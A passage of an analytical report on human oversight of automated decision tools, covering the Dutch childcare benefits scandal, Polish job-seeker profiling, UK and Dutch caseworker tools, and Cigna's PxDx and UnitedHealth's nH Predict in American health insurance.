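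Poorer parents tended to owe more because they had received more in benefits. The tax authority began systematic checks only after 2009, so a family could get demands for several past years at once, totalling tens of thousands of euros.

### From a risk score to a demand for repayment

In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. The fullest description is in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority trained the model on past applications that had been found correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, to score each new application or change between 0 and 1. Each month the 100 highest-scoring applications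 went to officials for a manual check, and low-scoring ones went through automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The head of the benefits branch said this alone could not produce a high score, but the regulator found its use unlawful and discriminatory. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and it corrected that statement only in 2019. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of parents' data, according to the tax news site Nextens.

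Officials could not see which indicators had produced a file's score. This may have limited automation bias a little, but they did know that the model had flagged the file as suspicious, and they had no way to test that suspicion. Because they didn't know what was supposed to be wrong, they would presumably have looked for any fault in the file. Under the all-or-nothing reading of the rule, a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for a parent to lose the entire benefit.

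Accounts differ on what happened to families immediately after the model selected them. Amnesty International writes that payments stopped. Its source, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found only that a manual check could delay a new or changed payment, and that the tax authority paid any arrears once an official approved the application.

Benefits did stop abruptly in some fraud investigations, including one into 232 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. According to Nextens, one of these families could not pay for childcare from September to December 2014 without the benefit. The tax authority then reclaimed their benefit for 2014 because they had not paid all their childcare costs. In April 2019 the Council of State accepted that they had been unable to pay because the benefit had stopped.

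Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. They could lodge an objection with the tax authority, but it rarely held hearings or used objections to correct its mistakes. If the authority had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and she lost the right to pay in instalments. Amnesty International also reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

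### Why the judges agreed

A parent whose objection failed could go to a district court and then to the Council of State, which received 1,875 childcare benefit appeals between 2008 and 2020. In the first cases, full repayment was often reasonable. Many parents could not prove they had paid anything, and one couple could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Some parents had given their login details to dishonest agencies that claimed in their names. The judges inferred the strict reading from how the provisions fitted together and from legislators' decision to leave out a hardship clause. They settled on it in 2011 and 2012, when they had seen relatively few cases.

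Later cases increasingly involved parents who had paid most of their costs but not all of their own contribution. The tax authority argued that if these parents had to repay only the missing amount, they would have no financial reason to pay their share, because its limited checks would catch few of them. The concern was real, but a modest penalty on top of the missing amount would also have given them a reason to pay.

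The judges were also aware of the political pressure for stricter enforcement. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and then claimed benefits in their names. Members of parliament repeatedly complained that enforcement was too lax, and the lower house voted down a request to investigate how harsh the repayments were.

The tax authority's representatives also gave the judges a misleading picture of repayment. They told the court that parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months, after which the tax authority would not collect the rest, unless there had been intent or gross negligence. In practice, the calculation of what a parent could afford left out some debts. Disputes about forced collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges saw little of it. In a July 2018 ruling discussed by Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik (2019), they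 still found that reclaiming a mother's benefit did not interfere with her right to family life.

The judges debated the strict reading at length in 2014 and 2016 and kept it both times. Some recalled that colleagues had put great weight on consistency, and that it was hard to voice unease about the result in a particular case. The judges did soften the rule slightly by limiting recovery to five years, disregarding rounding differences and steering about 100 cases towards a settlement.

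The Raad van State concedes that these settlements probably delayed a general solution. Nobody recorded them, and the district courts did not know about them. A parent who appealed to the highest court could get a lenient settlement, while another with the same facts who gave up earlier repaid everything. The settlements therefore made treatment less equal, although the judges had kept the rule for the sake of equal treatment.

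### How the court changed course

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in two rulings. The first requires the tax authority to apply the principle of proportionality when it decides how much benefit a parent is entitled to, even if she can prove only part of her costs. Under this principle, the harm to her must not be out of proportion to the purpose of the decision. The second ruling, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) analyse, requires the authority to weigh the parent's interests when it decides how much to reclaim. The court also invited parents who had lost under the old reading to ask for a new decision.

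The principle was already part of general administrative law, but the judges had thought they could not use it because they read the childcare legislation as leaving nothing to weigh. Van Ettekoven, the president of the judicial division, writes that the division regarded the law as mandatory until 2019. The review calls this a trap the judges had made for themselves.

By the counterfactual test, the judges had control all along, because judges at the Rotterdam district court had already shown that the rule could be read differently. The Rotterdam judges were applying a proportionate approach by the mid-2010s and explained their reasons in a letter, which judges from both levels discussed at a meeting in February 2014. The Council of State never replied to the letter, and its rulings did not address the arguments in it.

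The old reading was arguable. Most of the legal scholars who have since written about it think it was wrong, but a minority defend it, and scholars had published no real criticism of it before October 2019. A judge faced with an unclear statute can conclude in good faith that it gives her no choice. The Council of State's mistake was to keep treating the question as settled after other judges had given reasons to reconsider it.

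Officials at the tax authority were in a weaker position than the judges. After 2011, an official who wanted to reclaim only €400 would have had to go against both settled case law and the tax authority's own policy. The tax authority had proposed this reading of the law and the court had accepted it, so each could now rely on the other. Officials therefore had almost no real say over the amount, though they could still decide whether a parent's evidence was good enough. Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, objected in a 2017 memo, after the Council of State had ruled for some of the families whose benefits had stopped abruptly. The consultancy PwC later found that the tax authority had done nothing with the memo.

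The change of course also makes it hard to say whether officials had wrongly restricted their own discretion. Until October 2019, an official who reclaimed the whole benefit was obeying the law as the highest court understood it. Under the new reading, the same official had failed to use discretion that the law had always allowed. Requiring the Council of State to answer the Rotterdam judges might have solved this problem, but better software or fuller records would not have.

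### The hardship clause

A hardship clause allows an official to depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. The general law on income-related benefits, which took effect in 2005, had no such clause for the right to a benefit. The division of the Council of State that advises on bills had warned that schemes on this scale needed one, but the government did not follow the advice and the lower house rejected amendments to add it. Years later, the Council's judges treated the omission as a sign that the legislature had wanted strictness, which was a fair reading of what legislators intended in 2005.

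After the 2019 rulings, parliament added a provision that requires the tax authority to weigh interests and act proportionately. It also added a hardship provision for childcare benefit, alongside a general hardship clause, and a further safety net for cases the others miss. The court had already reached much the same result by interpretation, so the amendments may not have been strictly necessary. But officials no longer have to win an argument about what the statute means before they can help someone. They still have to notice that they have this power and use it, and the Australian officials dealing with job seekers did not do so after the wording changed from "must" to "may".

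### What the model caused and what the repayment rule caused

The risk model affected which parents officials checked, and the repayment rule determined how much those parents owed. The woman in the example would have had to repay €10,000 even if an official had found the €500 gap through a random check. Under a proportionate rule, she would have owed €400 even if the model had picked her file. But the model would still have discriminated against applicants without Dutch citizenship under that rule, and they would have faced more delays and demands for documents.

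The model cannot explain the whole affair. The tax authority began reclaiming benefits for 2005 to 2009 several years before it had the model, and the court accepted the all-or-nothing reading in 2011. If officials received 100 files a month from the model throughout, that was about 1,200 a year, too few to account for most of the tens of thousands of people affected.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. Amnesty International describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty's study is mainly about the model but does not attribute all the harm to it.

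The model and the rule made each other's harm worse. The model made parents without Dutch citizenship more likely to be checked, and the rule could turn any small fault found into a ruinous debt. The label of intent or gross negligence then made the debt harder to pay off.

If the judges had changed course earlier, some parents would have benefited much more than others. The Raad van State concludes that parents who could prove nothing would have owed the same amount. One family in the 2019 cases could not account for €8,016 of the €15,937 they had received for 2015, so they would still have had to repay about half. Parents would have gained most if the only thing they had failed to prove was some or all of their own contribution.

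### Harm, inquiries and compensation

Some families lost their homes because of the debts, and parents lost jobs, became ill or divorced. The harm fell disproportionately on people with an immigrant background or a low income. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The committee thought the highest administrative court should have set the statute aside. That would have been a bold step, because the Dutch constitution bars judges from reviewing whether acts of parliament are constitutional. The court achieved the same result more easily by reinterpreting the provisions. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, examined fraud policy more widely and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government.

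The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. With a fixed sum, parents do not have to prove their losses with old paperwork, as Australian job seekers had to. But it also makes mistakes about who counts as a victim very expensive. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. According to NRC, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for parents who had been treated unjustly.

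By the middle of 2026 the government had finished nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases and was working on claims for additional losses, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). It wants every parent who is entitled to more compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling many of these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is the junior minister who has to speed this up. Parents were waiting 180 days for the foundation to take up their claims, according to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). In October the government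 proposed clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support for parents, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

The position of the children is less settled. Some victims' children went into care, and the affected families were promised that all those files would be reviewed again. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not happen for the time being. It describes a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. In a ruling published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that one victim's children suffered. On 3 December, three members of parliament put questions to the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

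## Profiling of the unemployed in Poland: a power to overrule that was almost never used

Job centre staff in Poland knew they had a choice, unlike the Dutch judges and officials who believed that the law left them none. From 2014 to 2019, a computer program sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The staff member handling the case could change the result. According to a 2015 labour ministry letter cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, staff did so in 0.58% of cases.

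### From interview to profile

Before the reform, job centres chose what to offer each person. Mazur and colleagues, who compared the algorithm with the legislation behind it, report that about 90% of the unemployed belonged to a group with legal priority for training, subsidised work and similar programmes. In 2011, fewer than 13% got a place on one. The law therefore did little to settle who should get the places, and policy-makers complained that staff decided arbitrarily and favoured people who were easy to place. The ministry promised that a standard questionnaire would be more objective.

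The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of the answers, including age, sex, education, disability and time out of work, from the person's registration records. A client counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor asked the questions as if they were open-ended, then chose the closest answer from a fixed list, which the ministry advised staff not to show to the person.

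Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal's judgment on the system, explains the scoring. Each answer or combination of answers was worth 0 to 8 points. Twelve questions measured the person's distance from the labour market, and 11 measured readiness to work, such as how someone looked for jobs and why they had registered. One question, about what made it hard to take up work, counted towards both. More points meant poorer prospects, and long unemployment and low education were among the highest-scoring answers. The software weighted the two totals and compared them with fixed cut-offs to choose a profile.

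The shares in the table are official figures quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas.

| Profile | Prospects of finding work | Help the person could apply for | Share of the unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Good | Job placement; training, vouchers or a business grant in justified cases | 2–5% |
| II | Middling | Nearly everything the job centre offered | About two thirds |
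| III | Poor | A few special or outsourced programmes, which job centres rarely ran | About 30% |

Someone wrongly placed in profile III therefore lost access to most of the available help. Even profile II did not guarantee help, because staff still had to choose among the people who qualified.

The legislation required the profile to suit the person's needs. Mazur and colleagues found that the ministry had instead adjusted the formula on pilot data until it put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Officials later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. They did not statistically analyse people's needs or their chances of finding work. Officials chose the cut-offs partly to divide up a budget, and a counsellor who thought a profile was wrong was questioning one of these cut-offs.

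### How often staff changed the result

The 0.58% figure dates from the system's early days, when 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. At the national rate, a counsellor who profiled all of them would have changed one or two results.

Other figures are a little higher. AlgorithmWatch gives just under one in 100, also from early statistics, and *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the rate below 4%. The Constitutional Tribunal noted in 2018 that nobody had complete and current information on how often staff departed from the computer's result.

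The rate also varied widely between job centres. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres for its study of the system. The Tribunal cites the group's earlier figures from 35 centres. Staff at some of these centres changed profiles fairly often on their own initiative, while staff at others almost never did, or did so only when the unemployed person asked in writing. Even centres with similar numbers of unemployed people differed considerably.

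### Why staff rarely disagreed

Counsellors had very little time for each interview. Ministry statistics for December 2014 put the average interview at 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Interviews often took place in shared offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record. A counsellor who learned so little about someone would often have lacked adequate grounds for choosing another profile, even with plenty of time to write them down.

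Changing the computer's profile also took more work than accepting it, because the counsellor had to type a justification. If that took five minutes, it doubled the time spent on an average case. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those records. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska consider the written justification one reason counsellors were reluctant to change profiles.

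There is less evidence that staff feared their supervisors. AlgorithmWatch reports that they worried about repercussions if somebody later questioned a decision, but does not say how many felt this way. The local differences fit that explanation, because every centre used the same software and a tolerant manager could have made changes less risky. Accepting a profile also carried little risk for the counsellor, because the computer had recommended it and the unemployed person had no separate right to appeal against it.

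Trust in the score probably explains less. The ministry presented the tool as more objective than its staff, but when it surveyed all the job centres, nearly 45% of respondents said that profiling did not help them direct support better, while nearly 35% found it useful. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer was the ultimate decision-maker in many places. A counsellor can think little of a tool and still accept its results if disputing them takes time and might cause trouble. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how Polish staff supervised the algorithm.

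The ministry's manual described the purpose of this power rather narrowly. In it, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. The concern was that unemployed people would lie to get services they were not entitled to. This guidance would have encouraged counsellors to override the computer when someone seemed to be cheating, but it was less help when honest answers had produced the wrong profile.

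### Whether staff mostly agreed with the computer

A counsellor who accepts 99 profiles out of 100 may agree with all 99. Two thirds of people were put in the profile with the widest choice of help, so counsellors would often have had little reason to object. Some counsellors also welcomed profile III. One told the researchers that it was "a big plus" not to have to take care of the people in it, because this gave her time for people she could help. Staff at two job centres believed that most people in this profile had registered only for the free health insurance.

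Job centres could also get the result they wanted without changing a person's profile, because the law let them, in exceptional cases, offer profile II services to people in profile I. A senior manager described using this exception for the most motivated clients, a practice the manager called "picking raisins". These clients were likely to find work, which would improve the centre's results and earn its staff bonuses.

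These points make the low rate less surprising, but they don't fully explain it. The exception for profile I did not help a person wrongly placed in profile III. If counsellors changed profiles only when they thought the computer was wrong, it is hard to see why similar job centres would have used the power so differently. The dissatisfaction in the ministry's survey also suggests that these points are not the full explanation, though a respondent could dislike the whole scheme and still agree with most of the individual results. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

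### Discretion in the choice of answers

Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they chose. The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 options, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor said she chose "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was that employers wanted a registered address. If the problem was the person's hygiene, she chose the option for poor job-seeking and self-presentation skills. Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem connected to the homelessness, such as ill health. Another strategy was to make sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score, which also excluded them from most help.

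Conditional answers caused similar difficulties. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage, and the counsellor had to decide quickly whether this counted as readiness to do more to find work. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer. For instance, they might take past refusals of job offers as proof of low motivation without asking why the person had refused.

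Most of this was an attempt to fit complicated circumstances into a short list, but some people aimed for a particular profile. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The ministry had kept the questions and scoring rules secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that they were public information. Panoptykon then published them, and some unemployed people used them to manipulate their results. The override rate doesn't include either practice, and nobody has established how common they were.

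A counsellor who chose a different answer avoided the justification, the warning and the record of a change. This made it easier than an open override, both for helping someone and for acting on a prejudice. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so could not correct them. By the counterfactual test, counsellors had more control than the 0.58% figure suggests, but much of it came from choices that neither the ministry nor the person affected could check. Australian aged care assessors can slant their answers in much the same way.

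### The Constitutional Tribunal and the end of profiling

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, an independent official who takes up citizens' complaints, challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal ruled unanimously that part of the law was unconstitutional because parliament had left it to the minister to decide how job centres would determine a person's profile. Under the constitution, a statute has to regulate the collection of personal data. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on whether the scores were accurate or discriminatory, or on whether staff had enough control over them.

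The Commissioner had also argued that people needed an effective appeal against their profile, but the Tribunal held that the constitution did not require a separate one. The minister had told the Tribunal that an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded conversation between the counsellor and the unemployed person. This would have been difficult, but the lack of a record was also a good reason to worry about the answers counsellors chose. The minister pointed out that people could ask the job centre to profile them again at any time, but they would still have faced the same hidden list of answers, and perhaps the same counsellor.

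The data protection authority also objected in the case that the legislation did not rule out a profile produced by automatic processing alone, and that it lacked the safeguards a fully automated decision would need. The counsellor's power to change the result did not convince the authority that a person would really decide.

The Tribunal gave the state 12 months before the unconstitutional provision lapsed. Parliament could have written the data rules into the statute and kept the algorithm, much as Arkansas readopted its care formula with better public notice. The government instead abolished profiling by December 2019. By then the Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, had found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile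 III.

### The cost of disagreeing in Britain and the Netherlands

If an agency requires staff to explain their decisions only when they disagree with its tool, it may mistake the small number of overrides for evidence that the tool is accurate.

Britain's Home Office has a tool with the same imbalance, according to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends the next step in a case, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. Caseworkers must enter an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. After a rejection, they must also make sure the tool does not pick up the case again for the same recommendation.

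Privacy International worked this out from training materials and other documents released under freedom of information law. The group argues that the design nudges officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In a decision notice from the regulator, the ICO, the Home Office describes the tool more modestly, saying that the rules suggest what officials could consider next and save them from searching for suitable cases. But an official who accepts a recommendation to start removing someone is also making a decision about that person. The complaint does not say how often caseworkers reject recommendations, so the effect of the extra work is unknown.

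Similar concerns came up in a Dutch city that uses a program called Avola to apply eligibility rules and help caseworkers assess claims for welfare benefits. The city's public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker makes the final decision. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a study of the register, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) interviewed municipal staff and held workshops with staff, ombudsmen's researchers and civil society organisations. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might lack the time to disagree with Avola, or be reluctant to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check.

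The researchers based a hypothetical failure on this concern. Out-of-date records lead Avola to recommend refusing an eligible person, and the caseworker approves the refusal because the program seems only to apply the law. The example describes what the participants and researchers feared. None of the eight participants was a caseworker, and the study did not measure how often caseworkers disagree with Avola or what happens when they do.

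## American health insurance: clinicians who sign what software proposes

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 claims they refused to pay over two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in total. Polish job counsellors, by comparison, had about five minutes for each person. The Cigna figures are based on internal company records that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023.

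### Why a refusal needs a clinician

An American insurer can question a treatment at several points. In prior authorisation, it decides before the treatment whether to pay. During a nursing home stay, it can review whether to keep paying. In claims review, it decides what to do with a bill for treatment the patient has already had. It may refuse to pay because the treatment was not medically necessary, meaning that accepted standards did not call for it in that patient's condition.

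Medical necessity is a clinical question, so many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This doctor, usually called a medical director, works for the insurer. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

The requirement also made denials expensive. Former insurance executives said that a single denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a medical director then reviewed it. If a test cost about as much, the insurer was better off paying for it. Patients with small claims were therefore fairly safe from denial, as long as doctors had to spend time on each review.

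### Cigna's PxDx

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, joined Cigna in 2010 to look for savings. His team listed the tests and procedures the company would accept for each diagnosis, and called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. If a claim included a test or procedure not listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marked the claim for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusal in a batch with others. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

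Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had handled. One of them denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

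These doctors could presumably have declined to sign. But a doctor who has not opened the file has no adequate grounds for treating one claim differently from the other 49 in the batch, so by the counterfactual test the doctors did not control the result. The officials who wrote the list did. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage, which Cigna had been paying for without review. They estimated that the company would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", and Cigna added the test to the list.

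Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, received one of the refusals. His own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the test found one. Cigna called the test unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his records and, seven months after the test, found that it had been justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

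Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a later statement to ProPublica, the company said it had refused payment rather than care, and that any savings went to its clients. These patients had already had their tests, but someone left with a $350 bill may well skip the next one.

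A list like PxDx has some merit, because some tests are useless for some conditions and a fixed list treats patients with the same codes alike. Cigna could have published the list and told patients that a computer had applied it, but it would have had to admit that no doctor had reviewed the claim. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved the system. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

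### A forecast of recovery

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. About half of those eligible are in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits with public money. Under traditional Medicare, a patient who has spent three days in hospital can usually get up to 100 days in a nursing home if they need skilled care every day. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has managed its members' nursing home stays since 2019 through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020.

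NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will stay by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, whose stay the software estimated at 17 days. The records show how long people stayed, which is not always how long they needed to. Some earlier patients left because they had family at home to help, and others because they could no longer pay.

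UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from managers, describes how the company divides the work. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, review patients during their stay. They can approve more care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is still necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the case against Medicare's criteria. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home and to help set the date of the next review. The company says its doctors do not rely on the tool's forecast when they refuse care.

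This is a better design than PxDx because only a doctor who has the patient's clinical information can refuse coverage. The tool also has some merit. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that it helped them understand what patients would need. Nursing homes had profited for decades by keeping people longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home.

But the reporters' documents and interviews suggest that the forecast had more influence than the company says. NaviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date it forecast. In internal messages from 2021, coordinators complained that doctors were ending payment for patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything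 we're doing". The company said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

Doctors also had the forecast in some prior authorisation cases. According to UnitedHealth's filing, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing home care to a medical director, until the company ended the practice in May 2023. The company says its doctors never relied on these reports to refuse care. The doctors may believe this, but the reports could still have encouraged automation bias, and the filing does not explain why the reports were useful at that stage if nobody relied on them.

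In an older case, from 2019, the software estimated 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old recovering from a shattered shoulder. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she had recovered enough, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The case is weak evidence about UnitedHealth's own doctors, because Walter had a different insurer and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, but it contradicts naviHealth's general statement that the tool plays no part in coverage decisions.

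### The 1% target

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for coordinators was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, which it narrowed to less than 1% in 2023. The company applied the target to the total days for all of a coordinator's patients, so if the software forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed five more days, the other nine would have to cut a total of four days from their stays to meet the target.

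A spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson added that a supervisor would look for the reasons if a coordinator missed it, and that nobody would apply it to an individual patient. This is a fair defence of a company-wide target, because a forecast is an average. Some patients will stay longer than forecast and others will leave sooner, but the differences should nearly cancel out over tens of thousands of stays.

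Forecast errors cancel out much less for one coordinator. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, at 17 days, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of seven days. A coordinator with 27 patients at a time, as one of the reporters' sources had, would see about 50 leave each month. By chance alone, their average stay would exceed the forecast by more than 1% in about 43% of months, and by more than the 3% target allows in about 30%. A coordinator who did everything correctly could still have to explain poor results several times a year, and the easiest way to avoid this is to ask for fewer extensions.

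The documents listed the length-of-stay target among an individual case manager's goals, and a presentation to staff showed month by month whether case managers had met it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, said she had missed the target as well as deadlines for paperwork. She and two other former case managers said the company denied most of their requests for extensions. UnitedHealth says it considers many factors when it assesses clinicians. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation that the company used a 1% target to limit employees' discretion and punished those who departed from the forecast.

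Lack of time made disagreement even harder. The coordinator with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that allows an hour per patient, including collecting records, attending meetings and phoning the family. A training document told coordinators how to respond if a nursing home's nurse said that a patient could not safely leave. They were to cite the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the question was meant to elicit evidence, but it is much less reasonable when a coordinator has 40 patients and little time to listen to the answer.

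Coordinators also lost the power to approve some requests. Until November 2023, naviHealth required them to send most prior authorisation requests from permanent nursing home residents, and those from many people with dementia or open wounds, straight to a medical director. Two employees said the doctors nearly always refused these requests. The company disputed this, but also said it did not know its own denial rates. It said these cases were complex enough to need a doctor. On 8 November it told staff they could use more discretion. "You tied our hands so tight," one of them said, "and then all of sudden, you're just giving us freedom to approve stuff?" The restriction had been the company's choice, since the company could relax it without a change in law or software.

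Lynch used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. But the doctor relied on a file the coordinator had assembled, on a date the software had helped choose. Each could sincerely believe that the other had made the decision.

### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care that summer, and appeals failed. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict software in place of doctors to cut off care.

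In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract proceed. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on who deserved more treatment.

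The dispute is therefore close to a test of control. UnitedHealth emphasises in its defence that a doctor makes every refusal, while the plaintiffs argue that the software had in effect already settled the outcome. The company kept its promise if the doctor would have refused whatever nH Predict had forecast, but the promise was worth much less than it seemed if a different forecast would have led the same doctor to approve the same patient.

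The court has not yet decided which is right. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, but it does not have to disclose the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the software.

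The order also covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse care, but the court called these documents directly relevant. They may well be more useful than the source code, which could show how the software reached 17 days but not what happened to an employee who asked for 25 days.

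The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Some of the rise could be due to stricter doctors or rules rather than the forecast, because naviHealth took over the whole review process in 2019, including for rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it has never used nH Predict.

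The case is moving slowly. Hilton (2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*) reports that the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the company an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents. The court extended the deadline again in May, and in September it gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. It had not yet allowed them to represent other patients as a class.

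### What reversed appeals can prove

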